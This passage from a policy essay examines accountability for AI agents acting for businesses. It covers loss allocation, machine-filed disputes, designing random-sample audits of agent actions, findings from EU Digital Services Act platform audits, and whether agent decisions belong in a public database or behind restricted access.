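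The outcome of a dispute like this depends on what the customer asked for. Fortune (2026) describes an arrangement in which the agent's provider keeps the original request and converts it into limits that software can enforce. The customer approves the limits before the agent starts. If the agent later buys the wrong filter, a reviewer can compare the customer's words, the limits and the order to see where the mistake happened. The customer should probably bear the loss if they approved the wrong part number, and the provider should probably bear it if the agent ignored the right one.

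Few providers have accepted that responsibility. According to Chargeflow, under the terms of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. The wallet prompts the customer to approve each purchase, and prompts them again if a key detail changes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the loss when their software goes beyond its instructions. That would put the cost on the company best able to improve the agent, but it would require a record of the instructions that the provider couldn't change without detection.

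### Challenges filed by machines

Agents can also file complaints. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). Visa (2026) has announced AI tools to help banks and merchants handle disputes. If customers also use AI, software could soon write many of the complaints and replies.

More complaints aren't necessarily bad. In the invented example, 1,820 errors remained mainly because nine in ten of the people wronged didn't complain. Suppose that people's own agents start checking every action and challenge 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The retailer would receive 11,000 challenges instead of 500. Its reviewers would need 2,750 hours instead of 125, but they would correct 1,080 errors instead of 180. Those hours are still a little over half of what approving every action in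 advance would take.

Regulation E offers some fair ways to limit the workload. The customer must report the error in time, identify the account and say why they think there is a mistake. Once the bank has properly handled a claim, it doesn't have to investigate it again unless the customer raises it after receiving information they had requested. The bank can't charge for handling a claim that turns out to be correct, and the official comments warn that charging for unsuccessful claims could deter people from complaining in good faith. A small fee would stop many machine-filed challenges, but it would also deter people with little money and small losses.

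The retailer could add its own limits, such as asking an agent that files a challenge to name the person it acts for and the action in dispute. It could also group challenges that depend on the same fact, so that it investigates 1,000 complaints about one scale only once. It shouldn't reject a challenge just because software wrote it, since some people may rely on software because they need help with the language or have a disability that makes forms difficult.

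Platforms suspend users who complain too often without good grounds, while card networks put pressure on merchants. In the EU, the US and some other regions, Visa's monitoring programme covers merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, if these reach 1.5% of their online and other remote sales. This gives merchants a reason to fix whatever is causing complaints. But Chargeflow points out that disputes count whether or not they are fair, so many false ones could push an honest merchant over the limit. Counting only the disputes that customers win would be fairer, provided that someone other than the merchant decides the disputes.

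False evidence may become a bigger problem than the number of challenges. Anyone can now fake a convincing picture of a postal receipt in seconds, and a reviewer who judges it by eye will either accept forgeries or reject honest customers. Tom's receipt should have a tracking number, so the retailer can instead ask the carrier what the parcel weighed.

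## Auditing agents and publishing the results

In the hypothetical month at the retailer, complaints correct only 180 of the agent's 2,000 wrong actions. Some of the other people affected decide complaining isn't worth the trouble, but others, like Julia, don't know there is anything to complain about. An easier complaint form can't help someone who never notices the action, so the retailer also has to look for mistakes itself.

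### Individual rights and system-wide oversight

Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on individual complaints. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that a government must hear people before it takes something important from them. American proposals for regulating AI had focused on checking whole systems in advance, and Kaminski and Urban want to add the individual right to those checks. A hearing gives people an answer about their own case, and it can bring in facts that the system lacked, such as Tom's postal receipt, which a study of averages would not have produced.

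*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) objects to treating moderation as a series of small court cases. A company makes its most important choices earlier, when it writes the rules, tunes the software and decides how many reviewers to hire. Correcting one post at a time leaves those choices in place. Douek would rather have regulators oversee the system continuously, for example through yearly plans and quality checks.

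Supporters of the individual right can reply that a low error rate doesn't help someone whose account is wrongly closed, and that complaints reveal faults nobody was looking for, such as a broken scale. Supporters of system-wide oversight can answer that a random check might have found the scale sooner. They can add that the 165 million complaints platforms received in two years don't show how often the platforms are wrong.

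Tom's challenge gets his account back, and an audit estimates how many other people the agent has wronged without their knowing. The two compete mainly for reviewers' time. If the retailer has time for only one when it reviews minor actions, such as quoting a return deadline, the audit will probably do more good. For a closed account or a fraud flag, the retailer needs both.

### An audit in six steps

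Suppose the retailer wants to audit the 100,000 actions that its agent took in October.

1. Before October, the retailer publishes an error target of 2% and defines an error.
2. It fixes the cohort as every October action that affected someone, including refusals and ignored requests. If it reverses an October action in January, the reversal counts towards October.
3. An auditor draws a random sample from the whole cohort, whether or not anyone complained.
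4. Reviewers judge each action again without knowing whether anyone challenged it, what the retailer decided, or how the agent explained itself.
5. The auditor compares the errors with the retailer's reversals.
6. For part of the sample, the auditor follows the action from the log to its effect in the real world.

A company that sets its own target has a reason to set a lax one. Agarwal and colleagues would therefore require it to publish its internal target and explain any changes to it. The same requirements should apply to the definition of the cohort. If the retailer started counting 100,000 order confirmations as actions, its error rate would fall from 2% to about 1% even though it made just as many mistakes.

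The auditor can't draw the whole sample from the agent's log, because the log leaves out any actions the agent failed to record. An audit of refunds should start from customers' requests, and an audit of fraud flags should start from the payment company's list. For the landlord's agent, the auditor should start from the landlord's inbox, which still contains the removed enquirer's message.

As with Tom's challenge, reviewers need evidence from outside the agent's file, such as the weight the carrier recorded. The auditor should report separately how often the agent misapplied a rule and how often it applied a rule correctly to a false fact, because the retailer would fix the two problems differently.

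Suppose the reviewers find 55 errors in a sample of 2,600. That is an error rate of 2.1%, which suggests about 2,100 wrong actions in October. The retailer reversed 180 of them after complaints, or about one in 12. If that share falls the following year, fewer people may be noticing the actions, or reviewers may be rejecting more valid complaints.

The number of reversals can be higher than the audit seems to allow. The sample's margin of error puts October's total at no more than about 2,700 errors. If the retailer had reversed 4,000 October actions, all for genuine errors, that upper limit would be too low. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a conflict points to a fault in the measurement, such as mismatched cohorts or a bad sample. They had designed the comparison as a test of quality, but then realised that it doesn't work as one. An agent could get steadily worse and still pass,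 because an accurate audit would raise the upper limit along with the errors.

For the last step, the auditor traces flags from the log to the payment company to check that they arrived, and from the payment company back to the log to check that the log is complete. Zhao borrows this distinction from financial auditing, where checking that recorded events happened is separate from checking that every event was recorded. If the log lists 400 flags and the payment company received 412, the auditor has 12 to investigate. The auditor should trace corrections too, since a withdrawn flag may still be blocking Julia's card.

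### How many actions to check

To tell a 2% error rate from a 3% one, the auditor needs to review about 2,600 actions:

*n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 2,600*

The figure 1.645 sets the risk of a wrong verdict at about one in 20, both for failing an agent whose true error rate is 2% and for passing one whose true error rate is 3%. The auditor should expect about 52 errors in the sample if the true rate is 2% and 78 if it is 3%, and can conclude that the retailer missed its target if there are more than 64. At 15 minutes per action, the review takes 650 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for approving every action in advance. The sample size hardly depends on the total number of actions, so an agent that takes ten million actions a month needs a sample of about the same size.

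Other questions need different samples:

| Question | Actions to review |
|---|---|
| Is the rate 2% or 3%, accepting a one in five risk of missing the 3%? | 1,400 |
| Is the rate 2% or 3%, with a one in 20 risk either way? | 2,600 |
| Did the rate rise from 2% to 3% after an update? | 5,300 before and 5,300 after |
| Is a severe error rarer than one in 10,000? | 30,000, with none found |

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result. If they wrongly mark one correct action in 100 as an error, a true error rate of 2% will look like 3%. A second person should therefore check every error they report. Testing many groups separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a one in 20 risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

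Random samples work poorly for rare, severe harms. If one action in 10,000 wrongly cuts off somebody's income, October has ten such cases, and a sample of 2,600 has a 77% chance of missing them all. The retailer should instead review every action that could cause that kind of harm. If there are too many to review, software can rank them by risk so that reviewers check the most likely cases first. The retailer can also plant test cases before it releases an update, and ask the payment company to report any harm it sees. An acceptable error rate makes little sense for these harms, so one confirmed case should start a search for others with the same cause.

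### What auditors have found under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty, the auditor either gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or declines to give one. These opinions concern compliance with the law, so a platform can get a positive opinion on handling complaints even if many of its decisions are wrong.

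Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the first 19 audit reports, from 2024. Five of the 17 platforms that had to file statements of reasons in the public database fell short. Booking.com had not sent some statements to users or to the database, and a software bug stopped some of the Apple App Store's statements from arriving. YouTube filed 14% of its statements later than its own benchmark of four days. It might have passed if it had chosen a benchmark of a month. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also draws attention to benchmarks that platforms define for themselves.

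KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round, covering 23 services, with the first. The table shows the share of opinions that were negative:

| Duty | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Give users a statement of reasons | 26% | 5% |
| File statements in the database | 26% | 14% |
| Publish reports on moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Tell complainants the decision and their further options | 15% | 24% |
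| Tell people who report content the decision and their further options | 15% | 43% |

In the auditors' opinion, platforms got better at sending statements of reasons and worse at answering people who complained or reported something. The audits cover only about 20 services, so a single opinion changes a figure by about five percentage points. Only 46% of the opinions on whether statements were clear and specific were fully positive, and auditors found many statements without a legal reference, information on automation or ways to object.

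The auditors mostly criticised delays in handling complaints. Some platforms also restricted the disputed content or account data too early, which could help explain why outside dispute bodies so often fail to get the evidence. Ninety percent of the opinions on the rule that software alone may not decide complaints were positive. That is reassuring only if the auditors checked how long reviewers spent on each case, and KPMG found that the reports describe testing methods inconsistently.

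The audits missed faults that outsiders found with public data. According to Zornetta, few auditors in the first round systematically compared a platform's reports with its database entries. X's auditor found that the platform complied with the duty to file statements, although X was already labelling nearly all its decisions as manual. Some auditors did test the figures properly. Zalando's auditor, for example, applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from those the company had published.

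Companies are still publishing the 2026 reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) traces age checks, generative AI, scams and the guidelines on protecting minors through this year's risk reports, but not complaint handling. It also describes how little an auditor can enforce. The consultancy FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification.

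### Independence, disclaimers and access

Platforms choose and pay their auditors. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, so KPMG's comparison includes its own work. Article 37 bars conflicts of interest and prohibits a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. All but two of the 19 services kept their auditor for the second round. Google, for example, reappointed EY. Keeping the same auditor helps the firm learn complicated systems, but it also gives the firm a financial interest in retaining the client.

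X was one of the two that switched auditors. In 2024, FTI found that X failed nine obligations. In 2025, its new auditor, BDO, gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation. X may have fixed some of the problems, but it had also refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks. DSA Observatory also reports that BDO gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating X.

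BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. DSA Observatory suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Both concerns are understandable, but they lead auditors to withhold their opinion where doubts about a platform are greatest. In 2024, for example, auditors gave no verdict on whether Facebook and Instagram properly filed their statements of reasons. An auditor could instead publish the tests and their results, and leave only the legal conclusion to the Commission.

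An auditor may not get the evidence it needs. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems behind its transparency report, so its auditor couldn't tell whether the report was accurate. X told its auditor, FTI, that it had assessed certain risks from its use of data, but never produced the assessment.

An agent's auditor will face the same problems, probably with several companies at once, so the retailer's contracts with those companies should also cover the auditor's access. A regulator could assign auditors and charge the retailer for them, which would stop the retailer from replacing an auditor who criticizes it. However, an assigned firm might know less about the retailer's systems, and few firms may have the necessary skills.

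The audit rules may not change soon. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists complaint handling and dispute settlement among the provisions the European Commission will evaluate by November 2027, but doesn't mention audits.

### What an agent operator should publish

A published figure is useful only if somebody could show that it is wrong. The retailer could publish the following for October, with each figure chosen to expose a fault that platforms have already shown:

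| Figure (invented) | Fault at a platform | How the same fault would show |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 actions, grouped by their effect on people | YouTube filed 0.17 million rows for 29.95 million reported actions | The payment company counts more fraud flags than the retailer |
| Notices sent for 97,000 of them | X restricted Mekić's account without telling him | The other 3,000 need an explanation |
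| 500 challenges: 180 upheld, 320 rejected, none open | Google gave no outcomes for complaints about Search | The outcomes don't add up to 500 |
| 180 reversals, all of October actions | TikTok's reversals and actions probably covered different months | A reversal has no matching October reference |
| Error rate of 2.1% against a target of 2%, from 2,600 random reviews | TikTok once based its accuracy on appeals | The auditor can't find a random sample |
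| 5,000 actions approved by a person | Facebook labelled none of its decisions fully automated | The approval system has fewer than 5,000 entries |
| 171 of 180 repairs confirmed by whoever had to make them | Dispute bodies rarely hear whether platforms followed their rulings | Nine people are still waiting |
| Changes in definitions since September | YouTube's reversal rate fell from 40% to 9.6% as the reporting format changed | September's figures change under the new definitions |

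The error rate of 2.1% is slightly above the target, but 55 errors are fewer than the 65 needed to conclude that the retailer missed it. The retailer should therefore report "no evidence of a miss", a weaker claim than "target met". Agarwal and colleagues want a third result, "uninformative", for groups in which the check could never have revealed a miss. Without that result, a group with 30 actions and no errors would look like a success.

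The table counts notices but doesn't measure whether people understood them, so the retailer should also publish a few real notices with the names removed. The table also can't count people like Julia, so the payment company would have to report how many cards it blocked because of the retailer's flags.

### A public database or restricted access

Critics of the DSA's database doubt that publishing every decision achieves much. ITIF supports transparency in principle because it leaves platforms free to set their own rules on speech. But after reviewing millions of entries from one day, it concluded that they give no meaningful insight into the law's effect on free speech. The entries didn't show, for example, whether a platform had also applied a decision outside the EU. Tessa and colleagues want more checking rather than less reporting, but they agree that the form lets a platform technically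 comply while giving only vague details.

A database of agent actions could be even less informative, because agents do so many different things. Reviewing 2,600 actions carefully would reveal more about an agent's errors than millions of rows recording that it "applied company policy". But the platforms' rows have been useful. Outsiders used them, without needing anyone's permission, to find YouTube's missing entries, Meta's doubtful automation labels and X's late filing.

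Privacy is the main argument against copying the database for agents. A row about a returned €180 coffee machine, with a date and a small town, could identify Tom to his neighbours even without his name. Removing those details would protect him, but the row would then be as uninformative as Facebook's. Publishing many refusals next to many approvals could also help fraudsters work out which weight difference triggers a refusal. Filing would be little work for a retailer whose software could do it automatically, but the requirement would be hard to justify for a landlord with one flat.

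Restricted access avoids most of these problems, because approved auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality. But someone has to grant that access, and platforms have often been slow to do so. Public authorities can be just as reluctant. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's handling of X's first risk assessment, which the Commission had received in September 2023.

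Combining the two systems would suit agents better than using either alone. The retailer would publish its totals, the full audit report and a hundred anonymised cases that the auditor picked at random. Auditors and researchers could inspect everything else. The retailer would have a deadline for answering their requests, and they could appeal a refusal. The retailer could also publish a list of its reference numbers with no other details. Tom could then check that 4471-B was on the list the auditor sampled from, without anyone else learning anything about him.

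A landlord with one flat would only have to keep records and, if someone complained, show them to a reviewer. The company that supplies the same agent to thousands of landlords could publish the totals for all of them, and it would be much more likely than any one landlord to notice that the agent confuses people who share a surname.
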